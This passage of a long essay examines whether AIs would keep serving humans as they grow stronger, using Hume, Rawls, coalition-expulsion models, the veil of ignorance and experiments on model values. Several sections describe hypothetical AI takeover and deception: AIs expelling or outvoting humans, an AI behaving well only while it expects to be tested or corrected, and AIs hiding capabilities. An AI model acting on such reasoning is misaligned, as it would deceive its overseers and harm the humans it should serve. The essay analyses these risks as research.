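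Designers could look for evidence inside the AI, as Arghal and colleagues did when they decoded a model's plans. Designers could also make the AI believe it was the stronger party and see what it did. But an AI capable enough to be dangerous might recognise the test, and would then have a strong reason to behave well.

Hume thought that justice had spread over time. Families adopted rules to live together, then extended them when they joined into societies, and again when societies began to deal with one another. He explained each extension by its usefulness to those involved, and thought the rules lost their force beyond the people who were useful to each other. His history therefore offers only limited encouragement to anyone who hopes that AIs will come to apply rules of justice widely.

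Rawls was more hopeful, because he thought that people who grow up under fair institutions tend to develop a sense of justice, and that people who agree to a truce can slowly come to accept its terms on principle as they get used to it and learn to trust each other. That could happen with AIs too, but Rawls was describing human psychology. Children learn fairness over many years among people of roughly equal strength, and an AI might go from 5 to 1,000 much faster than that.

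### A rule built into the AI

A shift in power wouldn't matter in the same way if the rule were part of the AI's objective. A route-finding program still looks for the shortest route when someone moves it to a faster computer. Similarly, an AI whose objective really was to empower all agents would have no motive to abandon humans at 1,000, and would be better at helping them. Hume and Gauthier both start from self-interested people who accept limits because they benefit from doing so. This AI would already aim to help, so humans wouldn't need the power to punish it or anything to offer it.

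If designers can reliably build in a rule to serve all agents, they could build in "serve all humans" just as reliably, and the second rule's plainer wording would be harder to reinterpret.

The case that a wide rule is more robust is stronger if the rule is a norm that AIs can drop, because self-interested AIs might support a norm that also protected them. But a threshold of 50 would protect an AI at 1,000 as well as a threshold of 3 would. That AI would have a selfish reason to keep the lower threshold only if it needed humans, expected to become much weaker itself, or feared that excluding humans would lead to further expulsions.

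Designers may also fail to build in the rule they intended. Training might produce an AI that empowers humans only because it expects them to correct it otherwise, and its good behaviour would then last only as long as that expectation. Even if the designers succeed and the AI would never change its own objective, the company that owns it could change the threshold next year, or a stronger AI with a different objective could overpower it.

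Some objectives would stay fixed but refer to a norm that can change. Suppose designers train an AI to follow whatever rules the most capable agents around it agree on. While those agents are human, they set the threshold for being served at 3, and the AI serves everyone above it. If AIs later become the most capable agents and agree to raise the threshold to 20, this AI will stop serving humans, without any ill will or any change in its own objective.

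## When members gain by expelling others: what coalition models show

An AI that follows a norm only while it benefits can still have a selfish reason to spare weaker members of its group, because if it helps expel them, it may be expelled next. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin worked out when that risk is enough to hold a group together. They studied governments without strong institutions, where no one enforces promises between rivals.

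In their model, each member has a fixed amount of power, which everyone knows. The members divide a prize in proportion to their power, so each gets more if the others have less power in total. In the simplest version, any subgroup with more than half of the group's power can expel the rest, who get nothing and never return. The subgroup may then expel some of its own members in the same way. Members foresee this, and nobody will join an expulsion if she expects to be expelled afterwards.

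A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it could expel the other members and then be safe from further expulsion itself. Whether a group is stable therefore depends on which smaller groups are stable, so we check groups in order of size, starting with one person.

### Why three can hold together when two can't

Suppose the members have nearly equal power, but no two are exactly equal. A group of one is stable, since there is nobody to expel her. A group of two is unstable because the slightly stronger member has more than half of their combined power and can expel the other.

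A group of three people is stable. Any two of them could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would then be alone with someone stronger who could expel her, so she refuses. This doesn't require anyone to be kind or fair. Lincoln warned a slaveholder that others could turn his argument against him, and the weaker member knows the same would happen to her if she agreed to expel the third.

Adding a fourth person makes the group unstable. Three of the four have more than half of the power, and they know that a group of three will last, so they can safely expel the fourth. They would expel the strongest, who claims the largest share. Groups of five and six are also unstable, because three members still have more than half of the power. In a group of seven, no three members have that much, and any remaining group of four, five or six would break up later, so all seven stay.

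In general, if k is a stable size, the next stable size is 2k + 1, the smallest group in which k members fall short of half. This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, the series that Acemoglu and colleagues report. If members have exactly equal power, k members make up exactly half of a group of 2k, which isn't enough to expel anyone, so the stable sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

| Size of group | Nearly equal power | Exactly equal power |
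|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stable | Stable |
| 2 | The stronger expels the weaker | Stable |
| 3 | Stable | Two expel the third |
| 4 | Three expel the strongest | Stable |
| 5 | Three expel two | Four expel one |
| 6 | Three with just over half the power expel the rest | Four expel two |
| 7 | Stable | Four expel three |
| 8 | Seven expel the strongest | Stable |

A group of seven can outlast a group of four, but a group of three can outlast a group of two or a group of six. So fear of further expulsions can hold a group together, but adding members doesn't in itself make the group safer. One more member can be enough to break up a stable group. The smallest possible group, a single ruler, is always stable.

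Narrow arrangements also survive in a different model, in which voters decide whether to replace their voting rule. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) proves that, under one pessimistic set of assumptions, three kinds of rule maintain themselves: a dictatorship, a near-dictatorship built around one voter, and an oligarchy in which any two of three members can decide. In two of the settings the paper covers, no other rules do.

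The series also depends on members being nearly equal in strength, and this condition gets stricter as the group grows. In a group of seven, the three strongest members could expel the other four if they were more than a third stronger on average. Applied to eight billion nearly equal people, the series would predict a stable group of 4,294,967,295, with everyone else expelled. But that group would be stable only if its stronger half were no more than about one part in two billion stronger on average than the rest. Real people differ by far more than that, so the prediction doesn't apply to humanity. The model is more plausible for a handful of governments, companies or AIs, or for large populations that act as blocs.

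Members also have to judge one another's strength correctly. If the second strongest of three people wrongly believes that she and the strongest are exactly equal, she will expect a pair to last and will help expel the third. The strongest will then expel her. People are often wrong about their rivals' strength, and AI systems that can hide their capabilities might be even harder to judge.

### When one member grows stronger

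Members don't have to be nearly equal for a group to last. Suppose three people have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. The strongest has less than half of the total, so she can't expel the others alone. If any two joined forces to expel the third, the stronger of the two would soon expel the weaker, so the weaker has reason not to join and all three stay. But if the strongest person's strength rises above 7, the combined strength of the other two, she can expel them both without help.

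But more power can also be a disadvantage. If all four people, with strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10, start out together, the strongest has less than half of the total of 22. The other three have 12 between them and form a stable group, so they expel her. She would have been safer with less power or in a smaller group.

The same reasoning can apply to humans who have become much weaker than AIs. Suppose humanity acts as one bloc with a strength of 3, and two AIs have strengths of 100 and 101. Together, the AIs could easily expel the humans, but the weaker AI would then be at the mercy of the stronger. While the humans remain, the stronger AI has slightly less than half of the total strength and can't take over. The weaker AI therefore has a selfish reason to keep the humans in, although they have less than 2 per cent of the total strength.

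This protection is fragile. Once the stronger AI's strength passes 103, the other two can't stop it from ruling alone. Humans also lose their protection if they stop affecting the balance. Among three AIs with strengths of 100, 110 and 120, no AI has more than half the power, and no pair would last. Adding humans to a pair wouldn't make it last, because the stronger AI would still outweigh its partner and the humans together. The three AIs can expel the humans and remain stable without them.

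Humans could even lose their place because the circle became wider. In the first case, humans had a strength of 3 and the AIs had 100 and 101, and the humans were safe. If a small community of uploaded minds with a strength of 2 joins them, the AIs still need only one weak partner to keep the balance between them, and the uploads would claim a smaller share than the humans. The two AIs and the uploads can therefore expel the humans and form a stable group, even though the humans are as strong as before.

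### Making expulsion harder

Requiring more than two-thirds of the power for an expulsion can get a weak member expelled, even if the rule is meant to protect weak members. Suppose three members have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Under simple majority rule, the two strongest don't expel the weakest, because the member with 5 of the remaining 9 would then expel the member with 4. Under the two-thirds rule, the two strongest expel the weakest, because their 9 out of 12 is still enough to do so, but 5 out of 9 is no longer enough for one of them to expel the other.

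For nearly equal members, a two-thirds rule changes the stable sizes to 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, so a group of four becomes stable and a group of three stops being stable. Whether a higher requirement helps a particular member depends on which smaller groups it makes stable, and a designer would have to work that out for each distribution of power. Only unanimity always protects everyone, and it gives each member a veto over any change the group might want.

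Promises not to expel can lead to expulsion in the same way. The weakest of the three is safe under majority rule only because the other two can't trust each other. If those two could bind themselves never to expel each other, they could expel her immediately, and the strongest member's share would rise from 5/12 to 5/9.

*Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) examines whether a coalition of everyone forms and survives when such agreements do bind. Once a coalition has signed, its members act as a single player and pursue the largest joint payoff. They fix the division of the gains when they sign and never revisit it. A weak member who gets into such an agreement is safe for as long as it binds, even if she later has nothing to offer. According to the paper, letting members renegotiate their shares would probably change its results about whether the coalition of everyone forms.

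So the ability to make commitments can protect weak members or get them expelled, depending on who commits to whom. This matters for AIs because they might be better than people at making commitments. Two AIs that could inspect each other's code, for example, might trust each other in a way that two members of a junta can't. They would then need a weak third party less to keep the peace.

### Fear of the next step

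In a later paper, *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin extend this reasoning beyond expulsions. Many political decisions also change who will make the next decision. People who look ahead may therefore reject a change they would like if they expect it to lead to one they would dislike.

In one example, an elite rules as an absolute monarchy. Both the elite and the middle class would be better off under a constitutional monarchy if reform went no further. But a constitutional monarchy would give the middle class enough power to introduce full democracy, which the elite likes least, so the elite keeps the absolute monarchy.

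Suppose the elite gets 5 units a year under absolute monarchy, 7 under constitutional monarchy and 3 under democracy, and that democracy would follow a year after the first reform. By reforming, the elite gains 2 units in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. If it values each year at a fraction b of the year before, keeping absolute monarchy is worth 5/(1 – b) and reforming is worth 7 + 3b/(1 – b). Reform is better only when b is less than one half, so only an impatient elite reforms, and it then loses power.

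Fear of what would follow protects the weakest of three people from expulsion, but in this example it keeps most of the population out of government. It favours the existing arrangement, whether it includes few people or many, as long as the changes people want would lead to something they would regret.

The 2012 paper also covers clubs, whose members decide whom to admit and then share future decisions with those they admit. Humans deciding whether to extend a circle to AIs face a similar choice. Five people might gain by admitting three AIs to a club that decides by majority vote. But the AIs would then need only two human allies to admit more AIs, and could soon outvote the humans on everything. The five might therefore sensibly refuse to admit even one. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who hopes that a human circle will gradually expand to include all agents, and it gets worse the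 more patient and far-sighted the humans are.

This may be an argument for starting with a wide rule, since a group that starts narrow could stay narrow. But if the five people foresee how the three AIs would vote, they have as much reason to reject a wide rule at the outset as to reject expansion later.

### AIs with a common aim

Cannell offers a different reason for a wide circle to hold together. He expects AIs that empower humanity at large to cooperate more easily than AIs with separate masters, though when he poses this as a question, he answers only "Perhaps yes". AIs with this shared goal could share or merge their models of the world, and might use cryptography to prove to each other that their goals match.

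He doesn't expect a common goal alone to produce cooperation. Two AIs with the same goal would still try to gain power at first, because each sees the world from its own position and can directly control only its own actions. But if they shared the same model of the world and could trust each other completely, they would cooperate almost automatically. He compares them to the two halves of one brain.

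AIs with the same aim have nothing to gain by expelling each other, whatever their strengths. If one AI can empower humanity better than the other, the weaker AI has reason to hand over its resources. Three rivals, by contrast, cooperate because each might be expelled, and they stop when one of them grows strong enough, much like the parties to Rawls's truce.

Two AIs that both serve only Alice would cooperate as readily as two that both serve humanity, because what matters is that their aims are the same. The case for breadth has to be that separate developers are more likely to arrive at the same broad aim than at the same narrow one. If one company built an AI for Alice and another built one for Bob, the two AIs would compete, but if both companies tried to serve everyone, their AIs could work together. Cannell doesn't make this argument explicitly, but it seems the most natural way to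 connect his remark to the number of agents an AI serves.

The argument supports serving all humans better than it supports serving all agents. Developers who choose "all humans" will mostly agree about who is included. Developers who choose "all agents" may use different tests of agency, and their AIs could then disagree about whether bee colonies and companies count. Two AIs that disagree in this way could end up competing for resources, much as Alice's and Bob's AIs would.

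Good coordination among AIs also means that anyone they leave out has more to gain or lose. In the example with strengths of 3, 100 and 101, humans were safe because the AIs distrusted each other. If the AIs merged, they would have 201 of the 204 units of power and would not need a weak partner. Humans would benefit greatly if the AIs' shared aim really were to empower them. But if both AIs had learned a slightly wrong aim, or one were only pretending to share it, no rival would remain to hold them back. Cannell expects selfish and altruistic AIs to behave very similarly at first. He offers cryptographic proof only as a possibility, and it would have to show what an AI's goal is, which is harder than showing that two AIs run the same code.

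### When the objective can't change

The coalition model is a poor fit for an AI with a fixed objective. Like Hume and Gauthier, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that every member is self-interested and wants a larger share. An AI whose objective really is to empower all agents doesn't seek a share, however strong it becomes.

These models also rest on the assumption that nobody can commit to anything, whereas a fixed objective is about as strong a commitment as there could be. An AI with a fixed objective won't expel one group after another, so nobody needs to protect a neighbour to protect herself. This removes the danger of successive expulsions, but also the only reason in these models for keeping a group together. The same is true of any fixed objective. An AI that served only Alice, and could never be altered, would be just as unlikely to drop her as an AI serving everyone would be to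 drop anyone.

The model applies again when several AIs have fixed, conflicting objectives. An AI that serves Alice will try to get her as much as it can, so it behaves towards Bob's and Carol's AIs much like a selfish member, even though it isn't selfish. If the three AIs have nearly equal power and can't make binding agreements, Alice, Bob and Carol may all keep their shares. If Alice's AI becomes stronger than the other two combined, Bob and Carol can lose everything, even though none of the AIs' objectives has changed.

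The model also applies to the people who control an AI. Suppose five companies with nearly equal influence build an AI together and instruct it to serve all five. The AI has no wish to drop anyone, but any three of the companies may be able to outvote the other two and rewrite the instruction, and the model predicts that three will do so. The model also assumes that expelled members never come back. That looks too strong for ordinary politics, where the two losers might regroup and return to power, but it could be realistic if a powerful AI is working for the other three.

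## Choosing a rule without knowing one's position: the veil of ignorance

When five companies build an AI together, three of them may later vote to cut out the other two, but at the start the companies may not know which side they will be on. Each might then prefer to give the AI an instruction that nobody can rewrite. Philosophers use this kind of ignorance in a test of fairness called the veil of ignorance, in which people choose a rule without knowing which position they will hold under it. Gabriel and McKee (2023), in *How can we build human values into AI?*, compare it to asking a friend to cut a birthday cake without telling her which slice will be hers.

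The test has two classic versions. The economist John Harsanyi gave the person behind the veil an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that she would choose the rule with the highest average result. Rawls gave her no probabilities. He thought she would compare the worst position under each rule and choose the rule where that position was best.

Suppose a society of six humans and four AIs with interests of their own has to decide whom a powerful new system will serve. The system is better at helping humans, so serving only them produces slightly more total benefit.

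| | Serve humans only | Serve everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the six humans gets | 10 | 6 |
| Each of the four AIs gets | 1 | 6 |
| Average over all ten (Harsanyi) | 6.4 | 6 |
| Worst position among all ten (Rawls) | 1 | 6 |
| Average and worst position among the humans alone | 10 | 10 less 4, or 6 |

Harsanyi's chooser prefers the narrow rule because its average is 6.4, compared with 6 under the wide rule. Rawls's chooser prefers the wide rule because under the narrow one she might be an AI and get only 1. If there were four humans and six AIs, the average under the narrow rule would fall to 4.6, and both would choose the wide rule. So Harsanyi's version supports the wide rule only when the outsiders are numerous enough, or lose enough, that their total loss exceeds the members' total gain.

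Each version can lead to conclusions that are hard to accept. If the wide rule gave everyone 1.1 instead of 6, Rawls's chooser would still prefer it, even though each human would lose almost nine points and each AI would gain only a tenth of a point. Harsanyi's chooser would let a few beings live terribly if that raised the average. The philosopher Lara Buchak takes a view between these two. As *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) explains, her choosers consider every position they might land in, but weight better and worse ones differently. A cautious chooser who counted the four worst positions double would value the narrow rule at 68/14, about 4.9, and choose the wide one, which gives everyone 6.

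### Hiding one's species

Rawls's choosers don't know their class, race, sex or talents, but they do know what they share "as free and equal moral persons" (*Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*). Donald VanDeVeer argued in 1979 that the veil should hide species too, so that a chooser might turn out to be any creature with interests. The philosopher Mark Rowlands defended a similar extension in the 1990s. Rawls hides wealth and talent because nobody deserves to be born with them, and Rowlands points out that nobody deserves to be born rational either. A chooser who might turn out to be a hen would have a strong reason to reject factory farming. Similarly, a chooser who didn't know whether her capability was 10 or 1,000 would have a reason to reject a rule that served only the most capable.

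Rawls didn't extend justice this far. In *A Theory of Justice*, people are equal because they have a sense of justice, and they are owed justice because this sense lets them give it in return. He thought cruelty to animals was wrong, and that their capacity for pleasure and pain gave us duties of compassion. But he placed those duties outside the contract, and thought a full account of them would need a theory of the natural order and our place in it.

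Rowlands answers part of this well. A chooser has to be rational while she is choosing, but she might turn out to have severe dementia once the veil lifts. His reply is weaker against Rawls's point about giving justice in return, which concerns who is owed justice at all and can't be refuted by hiding more facts from the choosers.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) observes that people who imagine themselves behind the veil of ignorance seldom consider that they might become a cow. It also warns that if digital minds can have better lives than biological ones, an AI that bases its morals on Harsanyi's version of the veil, and so seeks the highest average welfare, might replace all biological life with digital life. Someone behind the veil who thought she might be one of the humans replaced would be less willing to accept this, but an average over only the minds that exist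 afterwards leaves those humans out.

### Who might be behind the veil

The last row of the table compares the two rules for choosers who know they will be human. Both Harsanyi's and Rawls's choosers then prefer the rule that serves only humans. Only the list of beings a chooser might become has changed, not the system or the payoffs. Anyone can therefore get a wide or narrow rule by adding AIs to the list or leaving them off. The veil can't settle who counts, because someone has to decide that before using it.

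How we count beings also matters. Suppose a beekeeper and a hive of 50,000 bees are behind Harsanyi's veil. If each bee is an agent, a chooser has one chance in 50,001 of being the beekeeper, and should choose the rule that suits bees. If the colony is a single agent, she has one chance in two. How we settle the earlier dispute over whether a colony is one agent or many would therefore determine which rule she should choose.

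Putting everything behind the veil, including rocks, would not fully escape the circle, because the chooser would still have to judge which things have interests. No one would have to decide in advance what to include, since she could ignore the chance of becoming something to which nothing matters, such as a rock. But she would have to decide whether it could be bad to be a thermostat or an insect.

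This version also supports serving a different group from "all agents". A chooser would take precautions in case she turned out to be a person in a coma who might still feel something. It's hard to see why she would take them in case she turned out to be a company, which pursues goals but has no experiences. Extended as far as it will go, the veil seems to support serving every being that can feel, as Moret proposes, rather than every agent.

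### Advice for al-Qaeda's programmers

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the original CEV proposal, contains a related test that hides a designer's identity from the person advising him. Yudkowsky says people sometimes asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He expected them to make a technical mistake and destroy everyone, as he expected most well-meaning researchers to do. But he also considered terrorists skilled enough to succeed and cautious enough to fear ruining the future of Islam.

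One of these imaginary terrorists asks what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence. A colleague suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and do what it says, but the others see that he never would. They need advice that could correct serious errors in someone who didn't know he was making them, and their best argument for it would be that he would want them to follow the same advice. Yudkowsky then asks what he would tell the terrorists, and resolves to follow that advice himself. He thinks they would advise him not to trust his present judgement, and to consult the improved wishes of the whole world. They would like him to consult only Muslims, but they know he wouldn't agree.

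Yudkowsky also imagines Dennis, who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. Other people can't reasonably tell an AI designer to give the world to them, because the designer will delete their names from any advice before reading it. They have to recommend a general policy, and for nearly all of them, "ignore people like Dennis" is a better policy than "obey whoever asks."

A rule that names no one can still favour the person who writes it. "Serve the tallest person alive", for example, has only one beneficiary. Yudkowsky sees a subtler form of this in proposals to consult only the wise and kind. He argues that programmers who write their own definition of wisdom are taking over the world by proxy, and that nobody would want al-Qaeda's programmers to choose the wise men.

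The critic who proposed consulting Nobel laureates rejected this reasoning because, he said, there is no such thing as a veil of ignorance. He agreed that he would rather al-Qaeda consulted all of humanity than a group of fanatics, but he didn't see why that should oblige him to consult all of humanity too. He was content to rely on his own judgement that al-Qaeda's group was worse than humanity as a whole and that the laureates were better. He also thought Yudkowsky was inconsistent, having argued elsewhere against a similar veil for disagreements about facts. Someone replied that an AI's programmer is ignorant of some features of his own morality, so his veil isn't imaginary in the way Rawls's is.

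The terrorists could give the same reply as the critic, but that doesn't prove him wrong, just as a doctor doesn't have to stop trusting her diagnosis because a quack trusts his. *Unit 5* makes a more modest case for the veil, defending it as a check on personal bias while accepting that it can lead us to ignore too much about the real world. The critic would have to show that his preference for laureates doesn't come from such bias.

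Even builders who are sure of their own judgement might want a common rule if they don't know who will finish first. Suppose five projects have equal chances, and each values an AI that serves its own chosen group at 10, a rival's group at 0 and all of humanity at 6. If every project plans to serve its own group, each can expect 2. If they all agree to serve humanity, each can expect 6. But a project that secretly breaks the agreement can expect 6.8, because it gets 10 in the one case in five where it wins and 6 in the others. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate than if all cheat, but each can gain by cheating. Yudkowsky writes that a determined altruist can always find a way to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Builders who aren't altruists would need some way to check each other's plans.

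His test is also limited to humans, since he leaves the status of chimpanzees to a later vote. We can imagine terrorists giving advice, but not chimpanzees. An AI could give advice, though, and if AIs were designing their own successors, we would want to tell them to include humans.

### Choosing a helper from behind the veil

Iason Gabriel suggested using Rawls's veil to choose principles for AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He thought that applying the veil worldwide might require AI to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned with human values. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, tested what people would actually choose. They recruited 2,508 people in the UK for five online studies and analysed the responses of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension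 test.

Each participant joined a group of four who earned a bonus by harvesting trees. The researchers randomly assigned each member to a field with many trees or few. In most versions, participants thought the other three members were people, but they were computer programs. An AI assistant would also harvest trees, and the participant chose the principle it followed. It could collect as many trees as possible by helping in the richest fields, or help whoever was worst off. Half of the participants knew their own field when they chose, and the rest didn't.

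Afterwards, the researchers assigned everyone a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The researchers focused mainly on people who had a selfish reason to switch, because their first choice had helped them but would now help someone else.

| Study | People analysed | What was different | Effect of the veil on choosing to help the worst-off (odds ratio) | Effect on keeping a choice despite a selfish reason to switch (odds ratio) |
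|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Basic version | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 776 | Larger repeat | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 707 | Participants played a real-time game | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 213 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | No significant difference |
| 5 | 196 | Charts and the labels "A" and "B" replaced descriptions | No significant difference | No significant difference |

An odds ratio of 2.6 would turn an even split into 72 per cent in favour of helping the worst-off. The first study's odds ratio of 9.3 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6. Weidinger and colleagues report that a majority of those behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. In a chart in Gabriel and McKee's summary, the share is almost three quarters, compared with about a quarter of those who knew their field. These figures are rough, because the caption also describes the second bar as about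 half as high as the first, which doesn't match those shares. Gabriel and McKee also say that the pattern appeared in all five versions, but Weidinger and colleagues found no significant effect of the veil in the fifth.

In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that choice when it no longer suited them, compared with 30 per cent of those who had made the same choice knowing their field. The veil had no such effect on people who chose the largest harvest. Of these, 29 per cent of those who chose behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 33 per cent of those who knew their field. But the extra round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by being consistent.

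In the first study, participants' attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness accounted for 51.2 per cent. Participants explained their choices afterwards, so some may have cited fairness because it sounded respectable. Even so, the results fit poorly with the idea that people behind the veil help the worst-off mainly to insure themselves against getting a poor field.

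According to *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024), several earlier experiments on choosing before learning one's role found no effect, and in those that found one, people behind the veil tended to be more generous. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the five harvesting studies.

The closest later work, *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026), repeats an older experiment with groups of language models in place of people. In the original, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked 34 groups of five students to agree on a principle for dividing income before they knew what their own incomes would be. Only one group chose to maximize the lowest income, and only one chose to maximize the average. Twenty-three chose to maximize the average with a guaranteed minimum, an option that Weidinger and colleagues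 didn't offer. In *NormCoRe*, 29 of 33 groups of language models also chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum.

The models agreed less consistently than this suggests. When Deck and colleagues used Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose the highest minimum, compared with 4 of 33 using American ones. When the models worked in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 in English. The researchers had also told the models to play university students, so the experiment can't show what an AI would choose if it might turn out to be either an AI or a human. The models may simply have learned from their training text how people usually answer questions about Rawls.

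All of Weidinger and colleagues' participants were human, and each knew she would be one of the four harvesters. The AI assistant was also in the group, but nobody could be assigned its position, and it received nothing under either principle. Participants chose how to treat members of a group that the researchers had already defined. The experiments therefore don't show whether a veil would lead anyone to widen that group, or whether a person who helped the poorest harvester would also help a cow.

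The fourth study comes closest to testing concern for other kinds of being. Participants who knew the others were bots still chose to help the worst-off more often behind the veil than without it. They may have been protecting themselves, since one of the poor fields could have been their own. They mentioned fairness less often than people who thought they were playing with humans, and the veil no longer made them significantly more likely to keep their choice once they had a selfish reason to switch. This hints that people feel less bound by a fair rule when machines benefit from it, though the study was small and the bots had nothing to lose.

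Weidinger and Gabriel told the magazine Nautilus that the work was a proof of concept and couldn't replace democratic ways of choosing principles for AI.

### When nobody knows who will be stronger

The argument that wide rules are robust relies on uncertainty that people actually have. In Rawls's thought experiment, a rich lawyer knows her position and agrees to set that knowledge aside. Humans deciding today whom an AI should serve really don't know whether they will still be the strongest party in fifty years. Even a selfish person, who has no reason to enter Rawls's thought experiment, has a reason to insure herself against losing that position.

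Relying on real uncertainty also avoids the circularity, because the list of positions comes from forecasts. A human may become senile, move her mind into a computer or come under the power of a stronger AI, but she won't become a hen. Real uncertainty therefore gives her a reason to protect the weak versions of herself, and perhaps to include beings that could gain power over her, but not to include hens. The imaginary veil supports including more kinds of beings than real uncertainty does.

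The real odds of holding each position also needn't be equal. Suppose that under a humans-only rule, humans get 10 each while they hold power, and 1 each if AIs take over and drop the rule. A wide rule gives them 6 each in either case, as long as the AIs keep it. By Harsanyi's method, the wide rule is better for humans only if the chance of a takeover is above about 44 per cent. If the AIs would keep the wide rule only half the time, and humans would get 1 otherwise, the chance of a takeover has to be above about 62 per cent. If the AIs would be just as likely to keep the humans-only rule as the wide one, humans do better with the humans-only rule whatever the chance of a takeover.

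People may also learn who will hold power. If it became clear in ten years that humans would stay in control, those who had supported the wide rule only as insurance would want to cancel it. In three of the harvesting studies, people were more likely to stand by their choices after learning their positions if they had chosen behind the veil, but they mostly seem to have been thinking about fairness. If insurance is the only reason for a wide rule, designers would have to make it permanent before anyone could tell which side would need it.

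## Setting a precedent that may later apply to oneself

People who feel sure of keeping their power have little use for insurance against losing it. In *Dissertation on the First Principles of Government* (1795), Thomas Paine gave them another reason for restraint. He warned that anyone who wants to secure his own liberty must protect even his enemy from oppression, because otherwise "he establishes a precedent that will reach to himself". This is precedent reasoning, which judges an act by the rule that others will learn from it and may later apply to the person who acted.

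Paine was writing in Paris in July 1795, a year after the end of the Terror, in which French revolutionaries had executed many of their former allies. He recalled that what was patriotism one day became treason the next. He had himself been arrested and imprisoned in France in 1793–1794, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Thomas Paine*. He thought an eagerness to punish led people "to stretch, to misinterpret, and to misapply even the best of laws". If so, a well-worded law won't protect anyone for long once officials are used to bending it against people they dislike.

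Paine made a similar argument about voting. A rich man who wants to keep the poor from voting thinks he is safe in doing so, since he may gain by it and expects never to have fewer rights than the people he excludes. Paine replied that this belief had already been fatal to thousands. He also held that a government is more secure when more people have an interest in supporting it, because people without a vote can still rebel. This is close to the claim that a wide circle is more robust, but his explanation only covers people who are able to rebel, which Hume's weak creatures were not.

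### Good's rule and the golden rule

I. J. Good, a British statistician who wrote in the 1960s about machines far more intelligent than people, proposed that, among beings of very unequal power, a person should treat those below her as she would want those above her to treat her. The usual wording of this rule is a later paraphrase by a writer who clearly remembered hearing it in the 1960s but couldn't find where Good had published it. Long before Good, the Roman philosopher Seneca gave slaveholders nearly the same advice in a letter. Seneca owned slaves himself and did not call for an end to slavery, so a person can accept the rule and still keep the hierarchy in place.

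Cannell connects the ordinary golden rule with external empowerment. He says an AI that empowers someone else treats her as it would want her to treat it if they changed places, as long as it would then care mainly about its own long-term prospects.

His claim describes how such an AI would behave but doesn't explain why it would come to behave that way. If designers built external empowerment into it, it would help humans whether or not they had treated hens well. Good's rule is advice to the humans, and how they would benefit from following it is less clear. The hens can't repay them, and a powerful AI gains nothing from the hens' comfort. Treating hens well protects humans only if it changes how the AI later treats humans. It might do so through the text and instructions used to train the AI, laws that AIs adopt, or reasons that an AI finds convincing.

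### Learning from what people write

Language models learn from human writing, which includes both recipes for veal and campaigns against it, and developers then train them further with examples and instructions. Price and Vold, two philosophers writing at Cambridge, point out that humans do terrible things to each other and to other creatures, and that we easily ignore the suffering of strangers. They want AI to do better for our own sakes, because we might find ourselves at the mercy of another tribe's AI. They add that we couldn't trust our own AI either "if we had taught it that not all suffering matters".

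They don't explain how an AI would come to apply the lesson to the people who taught it. The AI might learn a more general rule than people meant to teach. Suppose a model reads a thousand accounts of people sacrificing animals for human benefit. "Humans come first" fits every one of them, but so does "the more capable come first", and the second rule would be dangerous for humans once AIs were more capable than them. Other writing can help a model tell the two rules apart. For example, people generally put a newborn baby ahead of a clever chimpanzee, which fits only the first rule. For this purpose, the way people treat helpless humans may set a more useful precedent than the way they treat animals.

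Price and Vold also see a drawback to teaching an AI to care more widely than we do. Machines with higher moral standards might discourage lapses that people now take for granted, and we could lose the freedom to favour our own tribes. Price and Vold wonder whether anyone wants to live in "a well-curated moral zoo". A farmer who hoped his AI would learn to care about all suffering might find that it objects to his farm.

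### What models seem to have absorbed

*Speciesism in AI* (2025) compared language models with people. On a questionnaire about attitudes to animals, most models expressed slightly less prejudice than the average person. But in dilemmas about whom to save, the models favoured humans much more strongly than people did and consistently chose one human over many animals. In text-completion tasks, they often went along with statements about pigs, cows and chickens, but almost always refused when the animals were cats, dogs or dolphins. Newer and more capable models were not clearly better.

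Pigs are intelligent animals, so treating them differently from dogs looks more like human custom than a ranking of minds. The models seem to have learned people's exceptions along with their principles. This supports the idea that an AI can learn conduct from text, but it gives no sign that the models had applied that conduct against humans, and if anything they had learned to put humans first too strongly.

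There are reasons to be careful with these results. Psychologists designed the questionnaire for people, and a model may have learned which answers sound decent without this affecting its choices, which would explain why its answers don't match its choices in the dilemmas. Many people would also reject the moral position that saving one person instead of many pigs is a bias. And most dilemmas of this kind can't show which of the two rules a model follows, because the human is both human and more capable. A choice between an ordinary person and an animal described as cleverer would show this.

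Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked at how models value different people. They gave a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so that a habit of picking "A" would look like indifference. From many such choices they estimated how much the model valued each outcome, and then fitted a curve for each group of people:

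U(N) = a ln N + b

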